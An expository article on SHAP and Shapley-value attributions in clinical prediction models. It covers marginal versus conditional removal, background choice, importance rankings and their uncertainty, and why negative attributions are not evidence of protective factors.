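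In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to 25,535 people in a US health survey. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). When they included BMI in the explanation, conditional removal attributed part of the prediction to BMI and less to the other predictors. The attributions therefore depended partly on which unused variables the researchers chose to include.

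This does not break the null player axiom, which assigns zero attribution to a player that adds nothing to the value of any coalition. The axiom applies to the coalition values, not to the model's formula. Under conditional removal, adding urea to the empty coalition raises the value from 0 to 1.6, so urea is not a null player, even though changing the urea in a patient's record would never change the prediction.

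Supporters of conditional removal reply that the choice of predictors in a formula can be arbitrary. Suppose that creatinine and urea were always equal in real patients. A model that used only creatinine would make the same predictions as one that used only urea, but marginal removal would credit a different predictor in each. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show that any model of strongly dependent predictors can take many such forms. *InstaSHAP* (2025) likewise criticizes marginal methods for putting too much emphasis on a model's algebra and too little on the statistical structure of the data.

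On this view, an attribution should measure the information a predictor carries. Frye and colleagues tested whether conditional values do this by predicting LSD use from survey data on the use of ten other drugs. They trained 1,024 models, one for every subset of the ten, and used the Shapley formula to divide the gains in accuracy among the drugs. The results agreed with the full model's conditional values but not with its marginal ones. The original version of TreeSHAP is usually classed as conditional, but its values were closer to the marginal ones, so it only partly accounts for correlation.

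### Impossible patients

The main objection to marginal removal is that it runs the model on combinations of values that no patient could have. Rozenfeld mentions a person under 16 with a driving licence. Liu and Ungar (2021), in *Towards Cotenable and Causal Shapley Feature Explanations*, give a clinical example in which BMI changes but height and weight do not. The training data contain no such patients, so the model's predictions for them may be meaningless, but those predictions still enter the averages. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes an image classifier that tends to label pictures with many black pixels as dogs. If an analyst removes pixels by blacking them out, the explanation for a photograph of a dog will partly reflect this tendency.

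Frye and colleagues measured how often such errors matter in an artificial dataset. Each record had 20 readings of the same hidden quantity, except that in 1% of records the first five readings were of its opposite. A model learned to detect these odd records with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation should give the five largest attributions to the five reversed readings, but marginal removal failed in a quarter of cases when there was very little noise and in two-thirds when there was more. Conditional removal failed far less often. Marginal removal failed because it mixed records, which created odd combinations even where the original record had none.

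A developer can also exploit these artificial records to hide what a model does. Frye and colleagues adjusted an income-prediction neural network so that it no longer depended directly on sex. Its predictions stayed the same for 98.5% of people, but the marginal attribution for sex fell to zero. The two versions had similar conditional attributions because other predictors still carried information about sex.

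In a simulation with a linear model and three predictors, Aas and colleagues found that ordinary Kernel SHAP was less accurate than their versions once the correlations exceeded 0.05, but they measured accuracy by distance from the exact conditional values. Janzing and colleagues took the marginal formula for a linear model as the truth and found that conditional estimates differed from it. Both groups therefore assumed from the start which values were right. The test with the reversed readings is better evidence because its correct explanation did not depend on either definition.

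Impossible patients also cause no problem in a linear model, because an extra unit of creatinine changes the prediction by the same amount in every record, realistic or not. But flexible models such as neural networks and boosted trees, which are the ones clinicians most need explained, can behave unpredictably where they have no data.

Rozenfeld replies that the flaws of marginal removal are practical, caused by sparse data and models that extrapolate badly, while conditional removal is wrong in principle. With two correlated predictors, the conditional attributions are the average of two results, one assuming the first predictor causes the second and the other assuming the reverse. Both assumptions may be false, for instance if poor kidney function raises both creatinine and urea. This is a strong argument against interpreting conditional values causally, but a weaker one against using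 them only to measure information. It also does not help an analyst whose model already extrapolates badly to impossible patients.

Two of Janzing's co-authors later accepted that this problem was serious. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) describe ManifoldShap, which restricts the model's inputs to realistic combinations. They still criticize conditional methods for depending too heavily on the distribution of the data.

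Liu and Ungar suggest grouping correlated predictors, such as systolic, diastolic and pulse pressure. If the groups are independent, marginal and conditional removal agree. In the kidney example, creatinine and urea together get 0 under either definition. Grouping also helps with the unstable ranks of correlated predictors, but it cannot show which member of a group the model relies on.

### The model or the data

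Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the right definition depends on what the analyst wants to learn. They recommend marginal removal for understanding how a particular model works, which they call being "true to the model", and conditional removal for learning about relationships in the data, which they call being "true to the data".

Their example for the model is a loan application. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's predictors by attribution, and changed up to ten of them to their average values in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This is almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a predictor's marginal attribution is exactly how much the output changes when that predictor moves to its average.

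One experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso regression, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. Ranking genes by conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal attributions. The conditional ranking gave credit to genes that the regression had left out, some of which were causes of the simulated response. It can also give credit to genes that merely vary with a cause, so it can help choose candidates for experiments but does not test causation.

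Marginal removal gave similarly good results when the model was an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. The elastic net took seconds to fit, whereas the calculations for conditional removal took six hours.

Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context*, use constructed clinical examples to show that this choice between model and data is too simple. In one, a model adds a cholesterol measure to a blood sugar measure, and the patient scores 0 on both. The model weights the two equally, but marginal removal gives cholesterol an attribution of −0.5 and blood sugar −1.5, because the average patient scores 0.5 on cholesterol and 1.5 on blood sugar. Even marginal attributions therefore depend on the data. Conditional attributions also depend on the model, so they may miss a real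 relationship between a predictor and the disease if the model has missed it.

They recommend starting from the clinical question. Suppose a model recommends surgery only to men, and men are also more likely to be eligible for it. Marginal removal attributes the recommendation entirely to sex, which is what an auditor checking for discrimination needs to know, while conditional removal attributes part of it to eligibility, which makes the model look fairer than it is. But if a model uses weight as a stand-in for eligibility, a marginal attribution for weight is a poor justification for a doctor to give a patient. For that purpose they prefer Shapley variants that use a causal diagram, if doctors know enough to draw one.

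### What "interventional" refers to

Many papers and software packages call marginal removal "interventional", a word that in medicine suggests treating a patient. Janzing and colleagues mean an intervention on the model's input. They distinguish a patient's true characteristics from the numbers entered into the model, and their argument concerns only the effect of changing those numbers, so it requires no knowledge of what causes what in the body. Chen, Covert and colleagues prefer "marginal" to avoid this ambiguity.

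For example, marginal removal can show that changing the model's creatinine input from 3 to 1 lowers the predicted risk by 10 percentage points. Dialysis would also lower the patient's creatinine, but it would change urea, potassium and blood pressure too, and the patient's real risk might fall by more than 10 points, by less or not at all. Liu and Ungar blur this distinction when they move from the model's output to asking "what happens to patients' mortality rate if we change their blood pressure?", which marginal attributions cannot answer.

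### The choice of background patients

An analyst who uses marginal removal must still choose whose values to use as replacements. In the intensive care example, a healthier background reversed the sign of lactate's attribution. Changing the background also changes the base value. Suppose that a linear model adds 0.05 to the log-odds of death for each year of age, and that the patient is 60. Age gets an attribution of 0.05 × (60 − 45) = +0.75 against a general population with an average age of 45, but 0.05 × (60 − 80) = −1.00 against a geriatric population with an average age of 80. The model, the patient and the prediction are the same in both cases. The base value is 1.75 higher with the geriatric population, which exactly offsets the lower attribution.

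Both numbers are correct, but they come from different comparisons. Being 60 raises this patient's predicted risk relative to the general population and lowers it relative to geriatric patients. Neither sign shows whether ageing is harmful. Choosing a particular comparison group can be useful. Chen, Covert and colleagues note that background data from older men would suit a doctor who wants to know why an older man's predicted risk is high compared with that of other older men.

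A poor choice of background patients can make an attribution meaningless or hide the model's use of a predictor. If an analyst uses a single reference patient with zeros for every predictor, the attributions depend on how the data are coded. In an example from Chen, Covert and colleagues, being male gets an attribution of 0 when male is coded as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model that codes it as 1. Ter-Minassian and colleagues describe a model that gives a positive result only to men who can lift. If all the background patients are men, sex gets an attribution of 0 for every man, because replacing one man's sex with another's doesn't change the model's output.

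Most patients in a typical hospital dataset survive, so most background patients are survivors. In *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, Liu, Ning and colleagues studied whether this affects SHAP explanations. They trained a neural network to predict death from 21 measurements in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. Of the 44,918 patients, 8.8% died. They compared a background with the same share of deaths to one in which half the patients had died. They used Deep SHAP, a faster relative of Kernel SHAP for neural networks. It also relies on marginal removal, but the size of the effects may differ for Kernel SHAP.

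The predictors at the top and bottom of the ranking kept roughly the same positions, but creatinine, temperature and haemoglobin moved down, while lactate, heart rate and systolic blood pressure moved up. The researchers had marked 14 attributions that did not fit the general trend for their predictor, and 11 of these did fit with the balanced background. They regard many of the odd values as errors caused by the imbalance. They may be right, but a smoother plot is not necessarily more accurate, and they had no correct values for comparison.

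They also trained new models on only the highest-ranked predictors and measured the AUC, which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. With the top three predictors, the AUC was 0.747 for the balanced ranking and 0.733 for the original. With 12 or more predictors, the two AUCs never differed by more than 0.001. These results modestly support using balancing to choose a few predictors, but they come from a single network.

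Balancing the background can also change the signs of attributions. A background with more deaths usually has a higher average predicted risk, and so a higher base value. If the base value rises from 10% to 40%, the attributions for a patient with a predicted risk of 20% sum to −20 percentage points instead of +10. At least one attribution must then be negative, even if all of them were positive before.

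## How predictors are ranked

An attribution belongs to one patient, but clinical papers usually want to know which predictors matter most to a model overall. To find out, researchers compute attributions for many patients, ignore the signs and take the average. If φ_j^(i) is the attribution of predictor j for patient i, its mean absolute SHAP value over n patients is

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_j^{(i)}\bigr|$$

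Attributions are averaged as absolute values because positive and negative ones would otherwise tend to cancel. In a linear model explained with marginal removal, signed attributions cancel exactly if the background consists of the same patients being explained, so every predictor would average zero, however strong it was. A mean absolute value of 0.3 on the log-odds scale means that the predictor shifts a patient's prediction up or down by 0.3 on average.

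### Bar charts and beeswarm plots

Most papers show the ranking as a bar chart, with one bar per predictor and the longest at the top. The length of each bar is the predictor's mean absolute SHAP value, which does not show whether high values of the predictor raise or lower the prediction.

A beeswarm plot has one row per predictor, usually in the same order, and one dot per patient in each row. A dot's horizontal position shows the patient's attribution, and its colour shows the patient's value for that predictor, usually from blue for low to red for high. For a yes-or-no predictor, red generally means present. Dots pile up where many patients have similar attributions.

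Nishino, Mase and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery*, show SHAP summary plots for models fitted to 35,702 operations at three Japanese hospitals. Low albumin generally raised the predicted risk of complications, so the blue dots, which mark low values, lie mostly on the right and the red dots, which mark high values, mostly on the left. This pattern shows how the model uses albumin, and the researchers warn against reading it as a causal effect.

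A beeswarm plot can also show differences that a bar chart hides. Two predictors can have equally long bars even if one shifts every prediction slightly and the other shifts predictions for only a few patients, but by a large amount.

### Strength and frequency

A predictor's rank depends on how strongly it affects the prediction and on how many patients differ in it. Take a yes-or-no predictor in a logistic model that is independent of the others, has coefficient β and is present in a proportion p of patients. On the log-odds scale, its attribution is β(1 − p) for patients who have it and −βp for those who don't. The mean absolute value is therefore

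$$p\,|\beta|(1-p) + (1-p)\,|\beta|\,p = 2p(1-p)\,|\beta|$$

For a given coefficient, a binary predictor's mean absolute SHAP value is largest when half the patients have the predictor, and it shrinks towards zero as the predictor becomes very rare or nearly universal.

| | Rare predictor | Common predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have it | 1% | 50% |
| Coefficient | 2 | 0.3 |
| Odds ratio | 7.4 | 1.35 |
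| Attribution if present | +1.98 | +0.15 |
| Attribution if absent | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Mean squared SHAP value | 0.040 | 0.023 |

The common predictor scores almost four times as high as the rare one, although the rare one changes the model's prediction far more for any patient who has it. At a hospital where 10% of patients had the rare predictor, its score would rise to 0.36 and it would rank first, even if the model's coefficients stayed the same.

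The last row squares the attributions before averaging, which gives more weight to large ones and reverses the order. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes these as the two most common ways to summarize SHAP values over a population. Neither order is wrong, but reporting only one involves a choice about how much weight to give large attributions for a few patients.

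*Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* (Ning, Ong and colleagues, 2022) includes a real example from criminal justice, in which a logistic model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. Only 3% of the 7,214 defendants were aged 18 to 20, but 79% of them reoffended, compared with 47% of older defendants. Age nevertheless had the lowest mean absolute SHAP value of the six predictors, while race had the second highest. About half the defendants were African American, so if race and age had equal coefficients, race would score more than eight times as high as age.

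For a measurement with a bell-shaped distribution, the mean absolute SHAP value in a linear model is about 0.8 times the coefficient times the standard deviation. Ranking such measurements by SHAP therefore gives the same order as ranking them by standardized coefficients, which are coefficients multiplied by the predictor's standard deviation. The two orders can differ for yes-or-no predictors. In the table's example, the rare predictor has the larger standardized coefficient (0.20, against 0.15 for the common one), but SHAP ranks the common predictor higher.

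Clinical studies have found close but imperfect agreement between the two measures when both are applied to the same model. *Machine Learning Approaches for Hospital Acquired Pressure Injuries* (Levy, Lima and colleagues, 2022) reports a correlation of 0.914 for a logistic model of pressure injuries (bedsores). *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning for thyroid nodule malignancy* (Fernández Alba, Carral San Laureano and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means identical orders.

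### Odds ratios, p-values and accuracy

The table shows how a ranking by SHAP can differ from one by odds ratio. A p-value instead measures how surprising the estimated coefficient would be if the true coefficient were zero, and it depends heavily on the number of patients. Suppose researchers fitted a separate model to each predictor in the table, and patients without the predictor had a 10% risk. The p-value for the common predictor would typically be about 0.13 with 1,000 patients and about 0.000002 with 10,000, but its mean absolute SHAP value would be about 0.15 in both cases. The rare predictor would have the smaller p-value at both sample sizes, despite its lower SHAP rank.

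In large datasets, p-values may not distinguish predictors. Ning and colleagues fitted a logistic model with 21 predictors to intensive care records from MIMIC-III, and two-thirds of the coefficients had p-values below 0.001. SHAP values ranked the predictors but did not show which differences in rank were larger than chance would produce.

Measures of accuracy compare predictions with patients' outcomes. One method shuffles a predictor's values among patients and records how much the model's errors grow. Another, called SAGE, applies the Shapley formula to the reduction in error from knowing each coalition of predictors. The mean absolute SHAP value is calculated without outcomes, so if a model has overfitted, a predictor can rank high even though it worsens predictions for new patients. SAGE can give such a predictor a negative score.

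A predictor's rank doesn't measure how much accuracy the model would lose if it were refitted without that predictor, because the remaining predictors can take over its role. If a model uses two nearly interchangeable blood tests, both may rank high, yet dropping either one may barely reduce accuracy. A low-ranked predictor isn't necessarily dispensable either, since the rare predictor in the table may be essential for estimating risk in the 1% of patients who have it.

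### Scale, coding and correlation

Switching from log-odds to probabilities can change the ranking of predictors. Suppose a model has two independent predictors, heart failure and male sex, and predicts a 1% risk of death for a woman without heart failure. The predicted risk is 2.2% for a man without heart failure, 6.9% for a woman with it and 14.2% for a man with it.

| Predictor | Patients who have it | Coefficient | Mean absolute SHAP value, log-odds | Mean absolute SHAP value, percentage points |
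|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 10% | 2.0 | 0.36 | 1.6 |
| Male sex | 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.9 |

The top-ranked predictor is male sex when SHAP values are in log-odds and heart failure when they are in percentage points. At low risks, adding to the log-odds roughly multiplies the risk, so a large coefficient has more influence on the probability scale. Nishino and colleagues used log-odds for their logistic model and the raw output for their tree models, and they did not compare the sizes of SHAP values between algorithms.

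A predictor's rank also depends on how analysts code the data. If 20% of patients have diabetes and its coefficient is 0.5, its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.16. If the records instead use four diabetes codes, each applying to a different 5% of patients and each with the same coefficient, every prediction stays the same. But each code's mean absolute value is only about 0.05, so diabetes might disappear from a chart of the top ten predictors. Adding the four means gives 0.19, which is too high. To recover 0.16, the analyst has to add the four attributions for each patient before taking the absolute value.

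Published models often split concepts this way. The thyroid model has separate predictors for low and high levels of TSH, a hormone that controls the thyroid. Low TSH, which 29% of the test patients had, was among the top five predictors. Only one of the 429 test patients had high TSH, which made the high-TSH predictor unlikely to rank near the top. In the pressure-injury model, "low friction" and "average friction" are separate predictors, although both come from one item on a nursing scale.

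Models that make almost the same predictions can divide credit differently between correlated predictors, such as creatinine and urea, and this can change the ranking. Suppose one model gives haemoglobin a standardized coefficient of 1 and haematocrit, a closely related measure of red blood cells, a coefficient of 0, while another gives each 0.5. With marginal removal, haemoglobin would score 0.8 in the first model and 0.4 in the second. Another predictor that scored 0.6 in both models would move from second place to first.

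Adding predictors changes the ranking too. Albumin was among the most influential predictors in Nishino and colleagues' models when they used only information from before surgery. After they added seven measurements from during and shortly after the operation, the length of the operation ranked first with all three algorithms. A predictor's rank therefore describes only its place among the inputs of a particular model.

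### Shortening a lung-cancer questionnaire

A ranking can still be useful, as a study of lung-cancer screening shows. UK screening programmes choose whom to scan using two risk models that together need 17 variables. Collecting these and explaining the result takes 5 to 10 minutes per person, so assessing a million people would occupy 48 to 95 full-time staff for a year. In *Assessing eligibility for lung cancer screening using parsimonious ensemble machine learning models*, Callender, Imrie and colleagues (2023) looked for a shorter set of questions that would work as well.

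The team developed their models on 216,714 current and former smokers from UK Biobank, a large study of volunteers, and 26,616 heavy smokers from a US screening trial. Software combined several algorithms into a single prediction of the risk of developing or dying from lung cancer within five years. The team used Kernel SHAP to explain the models. When they reviewed predictor importance in their fuller models, they found that age, years of smoking and pack-years (packs smoked per day multiplied by years of smoking) drove most predictions. They then built new models with only these three predictors.

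The test used data from 40,593 current and former smokers in another US trial. The three-predictor model for death had an AUC of 0.803, compared with 0.811 for an established model with 11 predictors, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.18). It predicted 1.05 deaths for each one that occurred. In the full trial population, it identified 85.5% of the people who died of lung cancer within five years, while the US screening criteria identified 77.5% at the same specificity.

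Using the ranking to choose which questions to keep requires no causal claim. A model with only those questions predicted well on new data, and a misleading ranking would have led to a loss of accuracy in that test. The shorter model would be just as accurate if age were only a proxy for decades of exposure to polluted air. Smoking does cause lung cancer, but the evidence for that comes from other research.

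In the study's SHAP plots, years of smoking ranked first, followed by pack-years and age, and smoking for less than about 35 years had little effect on the predictions. Callender and colleagues connect this with the lung's ability to repair itself after a person quits. That may be correct, but the plots cannot confirm it. Pack-years are also calculated partly from years of smoking, so the order of these two depends partly on how the model divides credit between them.

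The shorter model was less accurate for some groups. Among people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or related lung conditions, it predicted 0.71 deaths for each one that occurred. The ratio was 0.73 for people with a family history of lung cancer and 0.59 for Black participants. The 11-predictor model's ratios for these groups were 1.18, 1.16 and 0.86, respectively. Only 3% of the UK Biobank participants had COPD or a related condition, so even a strong effect would have little influence on an average over everyone. Researchers have to check predictions within each group to find such errors, as this team did.

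### Would another good model give the same ranking?

A thyroid study by Fernández Alba and colleagues provides fairly reassuring evidence that different types of model can agree on the top predictors. They used 12 clinical predictors to estimate the chance of cancer in patients having thyroid surgery, training their models on 432 patients treated before 2019 and testing them on 429 treated later. Logistic regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and boosted trees had almost the same AUC, between 0.838 and 0.844. All three had the same six predictors at the top, led by microcalcifications, which are tiny calcium deposits visible on ultrasound.

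The models agreed less on the lower-ranked predictors. The logistic model's SHAP ranking had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the boosted trees' ranking, but only 0.69 with the random forest's. Fernández Alba and colleagues describe the rankings as broadly similar and say this doesn't establish that the models have identical hierarchies of predictors.

In Levy and colleagues' pressure-injury study of 57,227 hospital stays, the models ranked some of the top predictors differently. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.91, and a random forest and boosted trees each had 0.89. All three relied on friction, mobility and whether the patient could eat by mouth, and their overall rankings were strongly correlated. But poor nutrition, activity and moisture ranked high only in the logistic model, while smoking ranked higher in the tree models. A nurse who used the rankings to decide what to watch for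 would watch for different things depending on the model, even though the models predicted about equally well.

Levy and colleagues suggest that interactions, curved relationships and correlated predictors may explain the differences. Chance is another likely reason, because only 241 of the stays involved a pressure injury. Levy and colleagues recommend that a clinical expert choose, from among the best models, the one whose predictors best match clinical knowledge. This is a sensible way to choose a tool, but the chosen model's ranking then can't independently support the expert's view.

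Even models of the same type can rank predictors differently. Ning and colleagues developed ShapleyVIC to measure how much a predictor's importance varies among models that are nearly as good as the best one. They start with the best logistic regression, randomly alter its coefficients and keep the versions whose average error is at most 5% higher than the original's. They then calculate SAGE scores for about 350 of these models and combine the results, much as a meta-analysis combines studies.

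Race ranked second by SHAP in the reoffending model, but its average score across models was slightly negative, with an interval that included zero. Age ranked last by SHAP but had moderate importance across models, clearly above zero. These changes reflect both the use of more models and the switch from mean absolute SHAP values to a measure based on accuracy. An earlier analysis of near-optimal models, which measured importance by shuffling predictor values, also found that race was generally unimportant for this prediction.

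In the intensive care data, six of the top seven predictors by SHAP stayed in the top seven, but the order below them changed more. Creatinine ranked 14th by SHAP and 13th on average across the 350 models, yet it was in the top seven in 19 of them. Haemoglobin and haematocrit ranked lower in those 19. A researcher who saw only the best model might conclude that creatinine mattered little, although some models that relied on it heavily also predicted well. The 350 models may not represent all those that predict well, and the method can adjust only roughly for strongly correlated predictors.

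### Confidence intervals and tiers

Bar charts of mean absolute SHAP values rarely show uncertainty, which is difficult to calculate. Averaging tends to cancel random errors in signed attributions, but not errors in absolute values. If a predictor's true attribution is zero for every patient, any noise in the estimates gives it a bar of positive length. The noise can come from sampling coalitions or from fitting the model to a limited number of patients.

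Whitehouse and colleagues derive a method for calculating valid confidence intervals for mean absolute SHAP values, and they say none existed before. The usual statistical theory fails at zero because the absolute value has a sharp corner there, so they replace |φ| with |φ| tanh(β|φ|), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent and β is a tuning constant (not a coefficient). This curve is smooth at zero and approaches the absolute value as β increases. They increase β with the sample size and correct for errors in the estimated model and attributions.

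Their intervals are for the values that would result from knowing the true average outcome for every combination of predictors, whereas the bars in a typical clinical paper describe one fitted model. The former are closer to what many readers want, but they require stronger assumptions, including that mixing two patients' predictor values never creates an impossible patient. The proofs apply to large samples, and the simulations test a related method for estimating individual attributions, not how often the intervals contain the true value.

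*$\phi$-Table* (2025) fits a simple regression to the model's predictions, using the predictors that SHAP selected, and reports standard errors, confidence intervals and p-values for the coefficients. These statistics describe the regression, so they do not measure how precise the SHAP values are.

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) also proposes testing a ranking directly, one neighbouring pair of predictors at a time. The method addresses uncertainty in the values at the ends of a tree's branches, some of which may rest on only a few patients. It varies these values within set limits and calculates the difference in importance between each predictor and the next. The whole order is robust if every difference stays above zero. Otherwise, the data may still support grouping predictors into broader tiers. Comparing the differences is better than checking whether two separate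 intervals overlap, because a change in the tree often affects both predictors at once. The paper leaves detailed testing of the method to future work.

Ning and colleagues' intensive care results suggest that predictors fall into tiers of importance. The predictors ranked fifth to seventh had similar importance, and the importance of the last five was not clearly above zero.

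## Negative attribution, negative predictor and protective factor

A ranking by mean absolute SHAP value discards the signs of the attributions. Clinical papers often report the signs as well, and some describe a predictor with negative values as protective. This wording can run together three different claims:

- A negative attribution is a SHAP value below zero for one patient. It describes one prediction relative to a background.
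- A negative predictor is one whose presence or higher values tend to go with negative attributions across patients. It describes a model.
- A protective factor causes a lower risk, so removing it would raise the risk. It describes what happens to people, whether or not anyone has built a model.

### Smoking, age, a drug and a vaccine

Suppose a logistic model gives smoking a coefficient of 0.8 and 30% of the background patients smoke. With marginal removal, a non-smoker's attribution is 0.8 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.24 on the log-odds scale. The value is negative because this patient doesn't smoke, even though smoking raises the model's predictions and harms people. If the analyst recoded the predictor as "non-smoker", the patient's attribution would still be −0.24, but the model would now have a negative predictor, and calling it protective would only restate that smoking is harmful.

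Age can produce a negative attribution in the same way. If a model's predictions rise steadily with age, a 50-year-old in a cohort with an average age of 70 gets a negative attribution for age. Being 50 does not protect this patient, and the attribution will be slightly closer to zero when the patient turns 51.

A drug can be a negative predictor without being protective. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, half have mild disease and a 5% risk of death, and half have severe disease and a 25% risk. Doctors give a drug that has no effect on survival to 400 of the mild cases and none of the severe ones. Among those who take it, 5% die, compared with 21.7% of the rest. If a model's only predictor is whether a patient takes the drug, the base value is 15% and everyone on the drug gets an attribution of −10 percentage points.

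Conversely, a drug that helps can look harmful when sicker patients are more likely to get it. In *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, Abegaz and Frietze (2026) studied 3,975 people who had started a GLP-1 drug and used models to predict whether their blood sugar would be under control at follow-up. Insulin and sulfonylureas both lower blood sugar, but their use received negative attributions, meaning a lower predicted chance of control. Abegaz and Frietze interpret these treatments as markers of more advanced disease. Because the predicted outcome is desirable, reading "negative" as "protective" would also get the direction wrong.

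An effective vaccine can meet all three definitions. It lowers the risk of disease, the model predicts lower risk for vaccinated people, and vaccination has a negative attribution for a vaccinated patient. For an unvaccinated patient, the attribution is positive, although the vaccine is just as protective. If everyone in the background data is vaccinated, the attribution for a vaccinated patient is zero. If doctors vaccinate mainly frail people and the model has no record of frailty, vaccination can become a positive predictor.

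| Patient | Negative attribution? | Negative predictor? | Protective factor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker (predictor: smoking) | Yes | No | No |
| 50-year-old in an older cohort (predictor: age) | Yes | No | No |
| Mild case on a useless drug | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vaccinated, effective vaccine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unvaccinated, same vaccine | No | Yes | Yes |

A predictor with a negative attribution may or may not be protective. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that some of these predictors do lower the outcome, while others are suppressors, which improve a prediction by correcting another predictor.

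### "Protective" in published papers

Türkegün Şengül and Nemutlu Samur (2026), in *Glial biomarkers improve classification of cognitive impairment*, used proteins in spinal fluid to identify which of 333 older adults had very mild or mild dementia. Their methods section states that "a negative SHAP value indicates a risk-reducing (protective) effect". Higher values of one of the proteins, amyloid-β42, had negative attributions. In Alzheimer's disease this protein collects in plaques in the brain, which is the usual explanation for its low level in spinal fluid. A high reading may therefore be a sign of fewer plaques rather than a defence against them. The results section more carefully describes a lower predicted probability of being classified as impaired.

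In *Development and validation of a predictive model for myocardial injury in children*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) studied heart muscle damage in 222 children with pneumonia. Higher sodium, urea and carbon dioxide combining power (a measure of bicarbonate in the blood) were associated with lower odds of damage, and Zhang and Zhang call them "independent protective factors". They also say that the SHAP values, whose signs matched the regression, confirmed its reliability. But both analyses used data from the same children, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

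Zhang and Zhang then write that "active correction of electrolyte and acid-base imbalances can mitigate myocardial injury". They also list a urea level of 3.4 mmol/L among their quantitative targets for intervention, although they interpret low urea as a sign of reduced metabolic reserve. No child in the study received treatment to raise any of these levels as part of an experiment.

Other recent papers explicitly reject causal readings. In *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) predicted calcium deposits in the coronary arteries of 4,465 people aged 35 to 45, and write that "SHAP values explain model behavior rather than causal effects". *Unraveling the Impact of Serum Zinc Levels on Chronic Kidney Disease* and *A machine learning-based online prediction model for recurrence risk*, which concerns liver abscesses,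 contain similar warnings. Abegaz and Frietze also warn against causal interpretation several times, but their conclusion still uses causal language, calling diabetes duration and other predictors "key drivers" of blood sugar control.

Reviews give only a partial idea of how common each practice is. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 181 business studies that used SHAP or the related method LIME. About 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data, not only about the model. Kim, Lee and Seo (2024), in *CLE-SH*, counted the types of plot in 33 biomedical papers from a single week in April 2024. Neither review counted how often clinical papers call a negative value protective.

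### Five premises

An argument from a negative SHAP value to a protective factor needs five premises:

1. The software calculated the attribution accurately.
2. The sign shows how the model's output would move if the predictor changed.
3. The model's pattern exists in real patients, not just in their records.
4. The pattern is causal.
5. The effect would hold if someone acted on it.

Accurate calculation is the easiest to check, either by evaluating every coalition or by repeating the run with new ones. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) applied Kernel SHAP with default settings to a model whose exact curve was known, and the attributions lay almost exactly on that curve. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), however, reports little to no correlation between exact Shapley values and the output of SHAP. Part of that gap may come from different definitions,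 because the exact values in this line of work give every possible combination of inputs equal weight, while Kernel SHAP averages over background data. A test for calculation error has to compare values that share the same definition.

### Does the sign show how the model would respond?

Even in a linear model, the sign of an attribution alone does not show whether increasing the predictor would raise or lower the output. In the intensive care example, lactate had a positive coefficient but a negative attribution, because the patient's level was below average. A reader also needs to know whether the patient's value is above or below the background average. If it is below, a negative attribution means that the output rises with the predictor.

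This rule fails when the relationship between a predictor and the predicted risk is curved. Suppose two models predict the risk of death from blood potassium alone, and the background data contain equal numbers of patients with levels of 3, 4, 5 and 6 mmol/L.

| Potassium (mmol/L) | Risk, model A | Risk, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 8% | 12% |
| 4.5 (the patient) | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 12% | 8% |
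| 6 | 30% | 30% |

Both models have an average predicted risk of 20% over the background, so the patient's attribution is −10 percentage points in both. But raising the patient's potassium to 5 would increase the predicted risk in model A and reduce it in model B. Someone who sees only the attribution and answers that the predicted risk would increase with probability p is right about model A with probability p and about model B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for someone who never saw the attribution.

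Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorems cover every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. These properties roughly match the efficiency and additivity axioms of the Shapley value. For moderately rich model classes, such as neural networks, any such method can fail to improve on random guessing about how the model behaves near a patient.

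Completeness causes this problem because it ties the attributions to the model's average output over the whole background, and most of that average comes from patients who may be nothing like the one being explained. Two models can therefore have opposite slopes near that patient and still produce the same attributions, as long as their outputs elsewhere compensate.

The main theorem concerns the worst case, so it shows that any rule for interpreting attributions will fail on some models in the class. It doesn't imply that an attribution's sign misleads for half of all patients in a typical hospital model. However, Bilodeau and colleagues note that researchers have already seen many methods of this kind fail in practice.

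*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP outside medicine, with mixed results. It compared SHAP values for features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features directly. Most of the measured associations were no longer statistically significant after correction. Attributions for single cases gave some information about the direction of an effect, but averaging them over cases removed it. Different attribution methods also agreed with one another without agreeing any better with the measured effects. If clinical models behave similarly, the sign of an attribution averaged over many patients is no more reliable than the sign for one patient.

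### The reply from additive models

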